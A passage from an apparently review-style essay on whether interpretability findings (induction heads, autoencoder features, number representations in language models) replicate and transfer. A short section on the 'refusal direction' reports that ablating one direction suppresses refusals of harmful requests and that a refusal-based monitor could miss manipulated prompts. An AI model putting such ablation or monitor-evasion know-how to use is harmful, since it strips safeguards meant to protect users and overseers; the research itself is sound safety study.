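The theorem proves that a map exists, but the map it constructs may be too intricate to learn from data. So Sutter and colleagues also trained flexible maps, using a small reversible neural network. They tested these maps on the indirect-object task with an algorithm that has one intermediate variable, the order of the names. On new sentences, the flexible maps matched the algorithm perfectly even in Pythia language models with random weights, which can't do the task. With a linear map, the match became close to perfect only in a fully trained model that had learned the task.

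This is probably because a random network still preserves most of its input. A flexible map can compute the order of the names from the activation and then find another activation that produces the desired answer, so the map performs the task instead of the network. A flexible probe can also perform the task itself.

In practice, flexible maps don't fit everything. In a task that involved comparing pairs of inputs, one of three candidate algorithms stayed near 50% whichever map the researchers used, though they attribute this to a map that was still too small. Linear maps are much safer, but one may fail only because the network stores the information in some other way. A reader should check how flexible the map was and whether the same method succeeds on a random network.

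### The refusal direction

Interventions have also produced findings that hold up well without being derived from a theory. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues report that in each chat model they studied, a single direction strongly affected whether the model refused requests. Removing it sharply reduced refusals on a benchmark of 100 harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. No theory had predicted that changing one direction would be enough to produce these effects.

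These experiments are strong evidence that the direction affects refusal. Removing the direction suppresses refusal, and adding it induces refusal. The effect appears in many models and needs only a linear description, so the problem of overly flexible maps doesn't arise. Arditi and colleagues call the direction necessary and sufficient, which is reasonable for the effects they measured. But the experiments don't rule out other directions with similar effects, and later work found some.

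*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two of these results. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can all mediate refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from a direction for refusal, and found that a model may still represent a request as harmful when a manipulated prompt has stopped it from refusing. A monitor that relies on the refusal direction could therefore miss such a request.

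*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals over safety, missing abilities, and unclear requests. Each kind had its own direction, and related kinds had similar directions. Yet steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing more harmful requests and refusing more harmless ones. This helps explain why a single direction looked sufficient. If many directions affect the same mechanism, an experiment that measures only how often the model refuses can barely tell them apart.

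### Interventions during training

All these experiments change a finished network. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv et al., 2023) argues that this leaves out part of the evidence. A structure may be a side effect of training that contributes nothing, but removing it may still do damage because other parts have become entangled with it. And even if the finished network needs the structure, it might have learned the same ability without it.

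Some attention heads in BERT specialise in grammatical relations, for example by attending from a verb to its object. In one study, this specialisation appeared abruptly during ordinary training, at about the same time in every run. Soon afterwards, the model improved sharply on a test of telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. This order suggests that the specialised heads make the grammatical ability possible, but both could also result from something else that changed at that point.

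Chen and colleagues therefore changed the training. They added a penalty to the loss whenever the model attended strongly to grammatically related words. When the penalty applied throughout training, the specialised heads did not form and the jump in grammatical ability did not occur. Rewarding such attention throughout helped at first but made the final model worse. Applying the penalty only for the first 3,000 steps gave a better model than ordinary training, although the advantage was no longer significant after longer runs. The researchers infer that the specialised heads compete with another useful strategy, which benefits from a head start.

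This comes closer than any test on a finished network to showing that models trained in this way need a structure. But the penalty discourages the model from attending to the very words that grammar depends on, so the model may have failed because it had less access to those words, not because it lacked specialised heads. Penalising attention to equally close but unrelated words would show how much of the damage comes from restricting attention in general.

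## Which findings recur when networks are trained afresh

The specialised attention heads in BERT appeared at about the same point in every training run. This matters because a structure found in a single network could be an accident of its random starting weights. To count how often a structure recurs, researchers first have to decide how to recognise it in another network.

### Five ways to be the same

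Suppose head 4 in layer 3 of a language model copies names. If researchers train the same architecture again from new random weights, head 4 in layer 3 will probably do something else, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Neurophysiologists face a similar problem because neural wiring varies between animals. They compare cells by properties such as what they do, when they are active and what they connect to. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) borrows this approach and proposes five axes along which two networks can match.

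| Axis | Two networks match if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Function | A component in each does the same job | Both have a head that copies names |
| Development | The component appears at the same stage of training | In both, it appears after about 2 billion tokens |
| Position | It sits in the same layer, or at the same relative depth | In both, it is about halfway through the layers |
| Relation | It works with the same kinds of components | In both, it depends on an earlier head that detects repeated names |
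| Configuration | It has the same shape or place in the space of weights or activations | In both, the weekdays lie around a ring |

Trott treats a match in function as the minimum for replication and the other axes as further information. Anyone who reports that a circuit replicated should therefore say which axes matched. For example, the networks that learned modular addition from different starting weights used the same algorithm but different frequencies.

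### Previous-token heads

Trott tried the scheme on one of the simplest components of a transformer, a head that attends from each token to the one before it. The Pythia language models suit this because their developers trained each size several times from different random seeds and saved copies along the way. Trott used nine seeds at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and examined 16 saved copies of each network. For every head, he measured the average share of attention that went to the previous token in ten English stories, then tracked the highest share in each network through training.

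The timing was very regular. In all four sizes, strong attention to the previous token emerged around step 1,000 of 143,000, after about 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all 36 networks had an R² of 0.95, but this slightly overstates the regularity. The shares start low and end high in every network, so any curve that rises at roughly the right time will fit well. The narrow range of the onset, between about 512 and 2,000 steps, is better evidence. Larger models started slightly earlier and reached higher shares. The earliest copies also serve as a null model, since they show the same networks before training has had much effect.

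The position of the strongest head varied more. In the smallest model, it was in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others, and it varied even more across model sizes.

These results show only that attention patterns recur at a similar point in training. Trott acknowledges that he did not test what the heads contribute to the model's predictions.

### Induction heads

Previous-token heads are half of a circuit whose function researchers have tested. When a text has mentioned "the Dursleys" and the model reads "Durs" again, an *induction head* attends to the token that followed the earlier "Durs" and raises the probability of "leys". The embedding of "leys" doesn't indicate what came before it, so a previous-token head in an earlier layer has to add that information first. The induction head can then attend to a token whose predecessor matches the current one.

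Anthropic researchers first described induction heads in 2021, in small transformers without MLPs. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues then looked for them in 34 transformers of many sizes in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). They identified the heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, where memorised phrases can't help. A head qualified if it attended to the token that came after the current token's earlier occurrence and made the model more likely to output that token next.

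Induction heads formed abruptly in every model with more than one layer, usually between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. During the same period, the models became much better at *in-context learning*, which here means using earlier text to predict later text. Olsson and colleagues measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. This difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. At 0.4, the typical probability of the correct token is about 1.5 times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, hardly improved.

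The change also produced a characteristic mistake. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at completing "Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" every earlier time.

Two experiments tested whether induction heads cause the improvement in in-context learning or only appear at the same time. In the first, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each head could match on a mixture of the current and previous tokens, which makes a separate previous-token head unnecessary. If induction heads drive the improvement, it should then occur in one-layer models and come earlier in deeper ones, and both happened. In the second, they removed heads from trained models and found that small models without MLPs lost almost all in-context learning when they lost their induction heads. They did not run these ablations on their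 largest models, and they describe the evidence there as correlational. Some other ability that appears at the same time, such as combining the work of several layers, could produce both the induction heads and the improvement.

### The proofs that came later

Induction heads had been found in dozens of networks before anyone proved how they form. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) proves that, in a simplified setting, three gradient steps are enough to form one if each step changes a different weight matrix in a set order, whereas ordinary training changes all the weights at once. *Unveiling Induction Heads* (2024) proves that a transformer with two attention layers learns a generalised induction head, which selects which earlier tokens to match, when the data come from a random process in which each token depends on a few earlier ones. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) analyses the abrupt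 switch from predicting with short fixed patterns to using an induction head.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) give a more detailed account in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. Their network reads pairs of items and labels, then has to give the label of an item that appears again. Items and labels are random vectors of dimension D, and the network has 28D² weights, or 114,688 if D is 64. They prove that if all weights start at zero, training can only move them along 19 directions in weight space, whatever D is. Rotating all the items leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, and because of this symmetry the average gradient can't favour one item direction over another. Each block of a weight matrix must therefore stay a multiple of the identity matrix, a multiple of one fixed matrix that links the positions of items and labels, or a sum of the two.

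In experiments, only three of the 19 quantities grew large, and together they form an induction head. One makes each label attend to its item, the second makes the final item attend to the matching label, and the third copies that label to the output. Muşat and colleagues prove that the three emerge in a fixed order and that the total learning time grows with the square of the context length.

This second proof assumes that the other 16 quantities stay at zero, so it shows how quickly an induction head forms when nothing else can. The evidence that training selects the induction head from the 19 possibilities comes from experiments. The setup is also far from a language model, since it assumes gradients averaged over all possible data, tokens with no preferred direction, and layers that store their results separately instead of adding them together. The case that induction heads recur was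 already strong, and the theory adds little to it. It does add a reason for their sudden onset and a prediction about context length that the original observations did not contain.

### What induction heads explain

Olsson and colleagues also proposed that induction heads, or looser versions that match similar tokens, account for most in-context learning in large models. This broader claim has held up less well. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with *function-vector heads* in 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters.

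A function-vector head carries a summary of a task. To find one, researchers average a head's output over many prompts that demonstrate the same task, such as giving the opposite of a word. They then insert this average while the model reads a prompt whose example answers have been shuffled. If the right answer becomes more likely, the head has supplied information about the task that the prompt no longer contains.

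Yin and Steinhardt tested *few-shot learning*, in which the model sees ten solved examples and has to solve an eleventh. Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy much more than removing induction heads did. Removing induction heads lowered it more than removing random heads, but some induction heads are also function-vector heads. When they spared the strongest function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads.

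Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. When measured by the loss difference that Olsson and colleagues used, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as models grew. Size also matters for few-shot learning, where the two kinds of head were about equally important in the smallest model.

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports evidence that induction heads matter. Removing all of them left models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters performing at chance on artificial token sequences, while removing the same number of other heads at random had little effect. But predicting these sequences is closer to copying than most few-shot tasks are, and the comparison with random heads can't show how much of the damage came from removing induction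 heads that also carry function vectors.

Removing heads from a finished model also can't show whether the model needed them earlier. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads had begun as induction heads, but never saw a change in the other direction. They suggest that induction heads may help function-vector heads develop. Researchers could test this by removing induction heads during training, much as they suppressed the grammatical heads in BERT.

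Nobody in this dispute doubts that induction heads exist or that they copy. This copying has recurred in every model family these studies examined, but its importance for few-shot learning varies with model size.

### Autoencoders that disagree about the same network

Sparse autoencoders raise a different replication problem, because researchers can retrain the autoencoder without changing the language model. Any disagreement between two runs must then come from the method. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on a layer of Pythia-160M, using the same activations in the same order but different random starting weights. They matched the 32,768 units of one autoencoder to those of the other to maximize similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. They counted a unit as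 shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

Only 42% of the units were shared between separately trained autoencoders. For an autoencoder with 131,000 units on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Even among nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35% of the units in each had no counterpart in the other eight. Autoencoders with more units agreed less, and longer training increased agreement.

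A unit can look meaningful even if it has no counterpart in another training run. One such unit responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, but the most similar unit in the other run responded to stray characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder divides up activations in a useful way, but that its units are not a complete list of the features the model uses.

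*Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) objects to this pessimism. It reports an average similarity of 0.80 between paired units on Pythia-160M, using the settings that gave the highest agreement. The average was 0.51 for rarely active units and 0.96 for the most active ones. The 0.80 doesn't contradict the 42%, because it is an average similarity and the 42% is the share of units above a threshold.

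Two autoencoders can have high average similarity and still describe an activation differently. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, found an average similarity of 0.81 between standard autoencoders trained on the same language model. Each autoencoder used 40 units per activation, but the overlap between the active sets was only 0.40, which corresponds to about 23 shared units.

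The most detailed evidence comes from *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), in which Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of the units reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Deleting stable units damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than deleting unstable ones, even when the researchers deleted four times as many unstable units to allow for their lower activity. On a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stability disappeared, but automatic descriptions of the units could still score well. Checking whether a unit recurs is therefore useful even when its description seems plausible.

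The unstable units still had some structure. As a group, they occupied roughly the same region of activation space in every run, but each autoencoder divided that region differently. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data containing 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but units for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In such cases, only the plane as a whole is a finding that replicates. On GPT-2, more training reduced the share of unstable units only to about 8%.

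Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, show that good reconstruction is a poor guide to whether individual units recur. They compared autoencoders trained on part of the data with one trained on 500 million tokens from Gemma 2 2B. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the full version's, but only 2% of the units matched by a criterion like Paulo and Belrose's, rising to 29% with 50 million tokens.

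### Theorems that did not rescue the autoencoders

Replication is weak here even though there is a theory of when it should succeed. Song and colleagues adapt a theorem under which two dictionaries must be identical, apart from the order and scaling of their units. It requires exact reconstruction from a fixed number of active units, dictionaries in which no two such combinations give the same activation, and a suitable set of examples. Language model activations fail the first condition, since autoencoders always leave some of the variance unexplained. The third is also hard to meet, because the theorem's set has 940,800 examples even for their toy problem with 16 features, three active at a time. Their experiment used only 50,000 examples and still recovered the features with a similarity of 0.97, so the theorem's guarantee can't explain the success.

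Nelson and colleagues used theory to redesign the autoencoder. They prove that even two autoencoders with identical dictionaries can describe the same activations with different units. They also give conditions under which both the dictionary and the descriptions are nearly unique, including low reconstruction error and units that are nearly perpendicular when they occur together. Their full design allows negative values, penalises overlap between units that occur together, and uses a more powerful encoder.

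On artificial data with independent random features, the overlap between active units in different runs was 0.11 for the standard autoencoder and 0.997 for the design that Nelson and colleagues derived from theory. On Pythia-160M, their design reached 0.375, slightly below the standard autoencoder's 0.398, although its reconstruction was better. The simplest change, allowing negative values, gave the highest overlap, 0.631. Nelson and colleagues blame the training procedure for failing to reach the solution that the theory describes. Their experiments are a rare direct test of whether deriving a design from theory improves replication, and they found an improvement only on data built to suit the design.

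### Usefulness as an informal reason

Trott suggests two reasons why induction heads recur so reliably. Their function concerns tokens, the units the model processes, rather than a concept that researchers brought to the investigation. It also helps with the task the model is trained on, because text that has occurred once in a document often occurs again. Mechanisms with both properties should be more likely to reappear when another network is trained.

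In the autoencoder results, whether a feature recurs seems to depend more on how useful it is to the model than on how simply it can be stated in tokens. Many of Gerasimov and colleagues' unstable units respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation, which are very close to tokens. Stable units more often respond to phrases and grammatical constructions, and they matter more for prediction. The pattern may not hold for attention heads, which are a different kind of thing from autoencoder units.

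Even without a derivation, a mechanism's usefulness gives some reason to expect it to recur. Combining this with the fact that the induction circuit needs information from two steps, we can predict that one-layer transformers will lack induction heads and that the modified architecture will remove the obstacle. Experiments by Olsson and colleagues confirmed these predictions years before the proof about the 19 directions. But we can't predict from usefulness when the heads will form, in which layer, or whether another mechanism will later take over most of their function. Arguments from usefulness are also easy to invent after the fact, since almost any structure in a good language model might help with prediction. Trott chose previous-token heads partly because they were already well known, so their regularity doesn't test whether usefulness predicts recurrence. A fair test would rate possible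 mechanisms for usefulness before checking how often they recur.

None of these cases is a controlled comparison of findings with and without derivations. Most derived findings come from simple tasks and small networks, where there are fewer ways to solve the problem and retraining takes little compute, so they might replicate well even without a proof. Induction heads and autoencoder units also differ in much more than their theory. For example, testing whether induction heads recur means retraining the language model, while testing autoencoder units means retraining only the autoencoder. To isolate the effect of a derivation, researchers would need to look for findings of similar complexity, some derived and some not, in the same set of freshly trained networks.

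## Whether findings carry over to larger models

A structure may appear every time researchers retrain a small network and still be absent from the larger models people use. Arithmetic is the best test case, because there are proofs about small networks that do modular addition, and language models do ordinary addition. Answers wrap round in modular addition but keep growing in ordinary addition, so it is less obvious why a language model would represent numbers as points on a circle.

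### Waves in pretrained models

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, studied GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. After they trained it further on sums of two numbers up to 260, it got 99.7% of unseen sums right. They then measured how strongly each layer favoured each possible answer, and found that these scores rose and fell in waves along the number line.

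Waves with a period of 10 favour every number with the right last digit, and waves with a period of 2 favour every number that is correctly odd or even. Much longer waves favour numbers of about the right size. For 15 + 93, the short waves leave candidates such as 98, 108 and 118, and the long waves favour those near 108.

To check that the model uses the waves, Zhou and colleagues filtered them out of different layers and measured the accuracy:

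| Layers filtered | Without long waves | Without short waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLP | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The MLPs therefore supply most of the information about size, and attention supplies most of it about the last digit. The MLPs must also carry some information about the last digit, since filtering short waves out of both hurts performance far more than filtering them out of attention alone. The mistakes fit this account, since answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 without long waves in the MLPs, and by less than 6 without short waves in attention.

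The same architecture trained from scratch on sums alone developed no such waves. It reached 94.4% accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one. A smaller GPT-2 trained from scratch reached only 54%, but when Zhou and colleagues gave it number embeddings from a pretrained model, it reached 100% in all five runs. So the waves came from pretraining on text. No one would have expected this from the derivations for modular addition, in which the waves come from the task.

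GPT-J and Phi-2, two other open models, showed similar waves without further training. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the researchers could examine only the wrong answers, which were all off by a multiple of 10. This is weak evidence of waves, because a person who adds column by column and forgets a carry is also off by a multiple of 10.

### Where the periods come from

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for periodic patterns in the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999. Every pretrained model they examined had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, including word embeddings from the 2010s and models that are not transformers. A list of how often each number occurs in text had the same peaks, presumably because people write round numbers more often.

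A peak is therefore weak evidence of what a network has learned. Suppose an embedding has one dimension and puts the even numbers at 0, 10, 20, ... and the odd numbers at 1, 11, 21, .... The average odd number lies 1 above the average even number, which produces a peak at period 2. But odd and even numbers alternate along the line, so no single cut-off separates them. Fu and colleagues prove that a peak can be arbitrarily large even when no linear classifier does noticeably better than guessing.

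They also state that without a peak no linear probe can beat guessing. This is true of logistic regression, the type of probe they fit, but not of every linear rule. Suppose three even numbers lie at −1, −1 and 2, and three odd numbers at 1, 1 and −2. Both groups average 0, so there is no peak, but a cut-off at 0 sorts four of the six correctly.

In practice, too, a model can have peaks without usable features. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a larger peak at period 10 than a transformer trained on the same text. But a probe for the last digit scored about 0 on the LSTM and about 85 on the transformer, where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the training text with a random one, preserving only how often each number occurred, the transformer's peaks remained but its probe score fell to chance. The usable features therefore depend on the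 contexts in which numbers occur. Where models do learn these features, larger models have them too. Probes for periods 2, 5 and 10 were nearly perfect in models from 124 million to 671 billion parameters.

Fu and colleagues then trained transformers only on addition. Every run learned the same periodic features when the numbers had up to nine digits, which the tokeniser splits into blocks of three. When sums were below 1,000, so that each number was one token, the result depended on the random seed and the training method, and probes did no better than chance.

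This happens because splitting a number into several tokens makes its addition modular. In 745 + 612 = 1,357, the last output token is 357 and the 1 carries over, so the network must add modulo 1,000. A sum that fits in one token never wraps around. Since 1,000 is a product of 2s and 5s, periods of 2, 5 and 10 divide it exactly. In base 15, the usable periods were 3, 5 and 15, as this account suggests. In base 16 there were none, although the blocks still wrap around. Fu and colleagues attribute this to 16 having no coprime factors, which may be right but goes beyond the argument about wrapping.

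### A clock or a collection of rules

If language models have periodic number features, they might also add with the clock algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) argue in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B do. They describe a number's activation as a point on a *helix* made from one straight line and four circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100.

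They tested the description by patching. In GPT-J, inserting the real activation for a number raised the score of the right answer by 8.34, and inserting the fitted helix raised it by 7.21. A fit using the nine main directions of variation, as many as the helix has, raised it by 6.13, and a fit using powers of the number raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. This is strong evidence that the helix captures most of the information about a number that the model uses in addition. For integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, the nine directions did better than the helix, so number activations have structure beyond the helix.

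Kantamneni and Tegmark also found a helix for the sum. In GPT-J, attention heads move the two numbers' helices to the last position, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. But this doesn't establish that GPT-J uses the clock algorithm, because a model that represents every number as a helix will represent the sum as one too, however it computes the sum. The clock and pizza algorithms differ in how they combine the two inputs, and Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that they could not isolate that step.

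In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue instead that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, use a "bag of heuristics", many narrow rules that each have a small effect on the answer. One neuron in the 8-billion-parameter model activates when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of results in that range. Other neurons respond when a number is even or falls in a certain range.

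For each of the four basic operations, the researchers took the 3,200 most important neurons in the later layers and matched 91% of them to such rules. Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems that rule covers by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, and lowered it less on other problems. However, the matching was generous, because the researchers chose the types of rule by eye and counted a neuron as following a rule if it fit the rule on about 60% of the relevant problems.

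The two accounts conflict less than you would expect from their titles. A neuron that takes input from the circle with period 10 is most active for numbers with a certain last digit, which is also a narrow rule. A neuron that takes input from a long wave responds to a range of numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark described the important neurons in GPT-J as sums of waves, with 27 adjustable numbers per neuron, and the fitted values gave about 75% of the performance of the real ones. As with cosets and group representations, the same neurons can fit both descriptions.

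The disagreement is over whether the pieces together form a procedure that works for every pair of numbers. Nikankin and colleagues found that the rules sometimes fail to fire on problems they should cover, and that wrong answers receive slightly less total support from the rules. A clock algorithm that ran without error would not explain why GPT-J gets only 80.5% of two-digit sums right, but a noisy one might.

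### Two pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in 2024, adds 36 and 59. They trained a substitute for its MLPs made of 30 million units that are easier to interpret. They then traced how these units influence one another and checked the results by intervening on the original model.

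When Haiku adds two numbers ending in 6 and 9, one pathway estimates that the sum is near 92, and another works out that it ends in 5. Together they give the right answer, 95, which is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. GPT-2-XL divides the work between size and last digit in a similar way, but Haiku seems to get the last digit from a memorised table, with units for particular pairs of digits.

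The unit for 6 and 9 was also active in texts with no explicit sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model predict the year, 1995, by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced it with the unit for 9 and 9, the prediction became 1998. This is good evidence for the unit's role, because the citation is very different from the problem in which they found the unit.

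The method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. It also copies the attention patterns from the original model without explaining them, so it could easily miss a contribution from attention like the one in GPT-2-XL.

### Months without a twelve-month clock

The derived mechanism was most likely to appear in questions about the calendar. Language models represent the months in a circle, and "What month is six months after August?" is addition modulo 12, so a model could answer it by rotating its representation of August halfway around the circle.

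Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B instead adds 6 and 8 to get 14, as in any other sum, and then converts 14 to February. When they took part of the activation from "6+8=" at layer 18 and inserted it into a question about months, the model answered "February" about as reliably as it answers such questions without the insertion. When they inserted activation from the month question into a sum, the model gave 14 or, oddly, 114.

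The second patch rules out a calculation on the ring alone, because 14 and 2 are the same point on a ring of twelve months. Patches from different questions with the same answer also gave different numbers, such as 3 and 15 for March. When the model gave the wrong answer to a question about months, patching still recovered the correct sum in 63% of cases. The ring for the answer appears at the last position only in layers 22 to 25, after the model has computed the sum. Earlier interventions on the rings changed the model's answers, but they would have done so even if the rings only held the input.

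The addition still uses waves. Feucht and colleagues traced it to 28 neurons in layer 18, which fall into groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Removing them cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other MLP neurons in that layer cut it only to 86%. The researchers located the sum with distributed alignment search, which can activate dormant pathways. This is less of a concern here because patches between tasks had the predicted effects. But they studied only one model, and they don't know how it converts a sum of 14 into February.

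A model that represents the numbers it adds with periodic features may not use such features to compute their sum. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) fitted probes to a one-billion-parameter Llama model further trained on arithmetic. At the position where the answer begins, the probes could read the last digit of each input number but could barely read the last digit of the sum.

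### Which assumptions fail

Language models, like small networks, have periodic number features and combine several periods so that each rules out answers the others allow. The small networks' single clean algorithm did not carry over, and neither did their abrupt generalisation, since Fu and colleagues saw the number features develop gradually during pretraining. The periods also differ. With a prime modulus, no frequency has an advantage, so the frequencies vary between networks, while decimal notation favours periods of 2, 5 and 10 in language models.

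The proofs could not have settled any of this, because a language model breaks nearly all their assumptions:

| Assumption in the proofs | Language model |
|---|---|
| Answers wrap round at a fixed number | Sums keep growing, unless the tokeniser splits them |
| Numbers start as symbols with no history | Number embeddings come from text |
| Training covers every pair | Text contains some sums often and most rarely or never |
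| One hidden layer, no attention | Dozens of layers with attention |
| Neurons square their input | Other activation functions, sometimes with multiplication |
| Tiny starting weights, in the training-dynamics results | Starting weights of ordinary size |

Some of these failures matter more than others. Each of Llama's neurons multiplies two separate readings of its input. On the calendar and clock questions, about 17 of the 28 addition neurons had one reading that followed the first number and another that followed the second. Multiplying these readings supplies the products that the proofs get from squaring, so Llama is closer to the proofs here than a ReLU network is. Wrapping seems to matter much more, since the periodic features came back in every run when the tokeniser restored it.

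Long sums also involve carries, which modular addition doesn't have, so no derivation for modular addition covers them. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) plots activations from sums of several numbers and finds them grouped by the next digit of the answer and, within each group, by the incoming carry. Many of the errors fall between groups. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication, describes a similar account of ten-digit addition, in which noise pushes a carry signal over a boundary and makes a digit off by one.

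### Circuits found without a derivation

At this level of detail, findings without derivations have carried over about as well as those with derivations. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) tracks circuits through the training of Pythia models of several sizes and finds them consistent. Such consistency is more likely in what components do than in where they are, since the layer of the strongest previous-token head varied considerably in Trott's experiments.

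Nikankin and colleagues found the arithmetic rules in Llama models of both sizes, and in Pythia-6.9B from about a sixth of the way through training. On average, the neurons that still followed the same rules at the end of training accounted for 79% of the rules' contribution at earlier stages.

A method can work on a larger model even when the explanation it produces does not carry over. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) examines how the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model answers multiple-choice questions, particularly how it links the right answer to its letter. Activation patching and other standard techniques worked at this size and identified a small set of attention heads and MLPs. Some heads pointed to the correct letter, apparently by using the answer's place in the list, such as "third item". On ordinary questions, the researchers could compress what these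 heads read and wrote to a few dimensions without loss of performance.

When the researchers replaced the usual labels A, B, C and D with random letters, the explanation held only in part. The heads must therefore also use something else, perhaps the familiar letters themselves. The original evidence didn't show that the explanation depended on those labels, and the researchers learned this only by changing them.

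### Learning rates that carry over by design

Outside interpretability, one theory is designed to carry training settings from small models to larger ones. The *learning rate*, for example, controls how far each training step moves the weights. Its best value usually changes with the width of the network, and searching for it on a large model takes a lot of compute. *Maximal update parametrisation*, or μP, gives rules for scaling starting weights and learning rates so that a value tuned on a narrow network also works on a wide one. Simon and colleagues count such transfer among the practical benefits that theory has begun to provide.

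When a model is trained with Adam, a standard training method, μP divides the learning rate for hidden layers by the increase in width, so a rate of 0.016 at width 256 becomes 0.001 at width 4,096. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, however large the gradient is. A neuron adds up the weighted outputs of all n neurons in the layer before it. With random starting weights, many of the terms cancel. But training moves the weights in directions that match those outputs, so the changes add up, and the neuron's input shifts by an amount proportional to n. In a layer 16 times as wide, the same learning rate would cause a shift 16 times as large. The input and output layers follow different rules.

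The proof behind μP shows that as a network's width grows without bound, training approaches a definite process in which every layer keeps learning at a sensible pace. If the loss at each learning rate converges, the best learning rate should converge too. But the proof doesn't establish how wide the network must be before this happens. People widen a network because the wide one reaches a lower loss, so the narrow one is still some way from the infinite-width limit. For transfer to be useful, the best learning rate has to converge at a much smaller width than the loss does, and the limit alone doesn't explain why it would. The basic argument also keeps the depth and the number of training steps fixed, while larger models usually have more of both.

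μP works better than its proof can explain, but it was also built for this use. Width is a variable in the derivation, which shows what to adjust when width changes. The law relating superposition to loss also has width as a variable, and researchers could test it on models of different sizes. The theorems on modular addition contain the modulus and the number of neurons, but nothing that describes what happens when a network also has to learn English. Kunin and colleagues even place their starting weights far below the scale that corresponds to μP, so their proof covers a different regime from the one in which learning rates transfer.

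### What to check in the new model

For transfer, a derivation contributes a list of conditions to check in the new model. For periodic number features, the most useful checks are cheap:

- **The task.** Find out whether answers wrap round. This depends on the tokeniser as well as the arithmetic, so two models given the same sum may face different tasks.
- **The data.** Find out which numbers are common in the training text and whether their contexts distinguish them. Number frequencies alone can produce peaks without usable features.
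- **The architecture.** Check whether the components can carry out the operation that the proof needs. For the clock algorithm, that operation is multiplication.
- **The training.** Compare the starting weights, the loss and the coverage of examples with those in the proof.

If a condition fails, the derivation gives no reason to expect the structure in the new model, but the structure may still be there for another reason, as it was with the waves in GPT-2-XL. Even if all the conditions hold, the computation is worth testing separately from the representation. In Llama, the ring of months was easy to find, but the model did the addition elsewhere.

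## How much a theory should raise confidence

A derivation whose assumptions might not hold in the network being studied can't prove that a finding is real. It can still count as evidence, and simple arithmetic shows how much it should raise confidence compared with a better experiment.

### An example with invented numbers

As an invented example, suppose that 100 of 1,000 findings are real and 900 are artefacts. Real findings pass a weak test 90% of the time, and artefacts pass it 60% of the time. Then 90 real findings and 540 artefacts pass, so passing the test raises the probability that a finding is real from 10% to only 14% (90/630).

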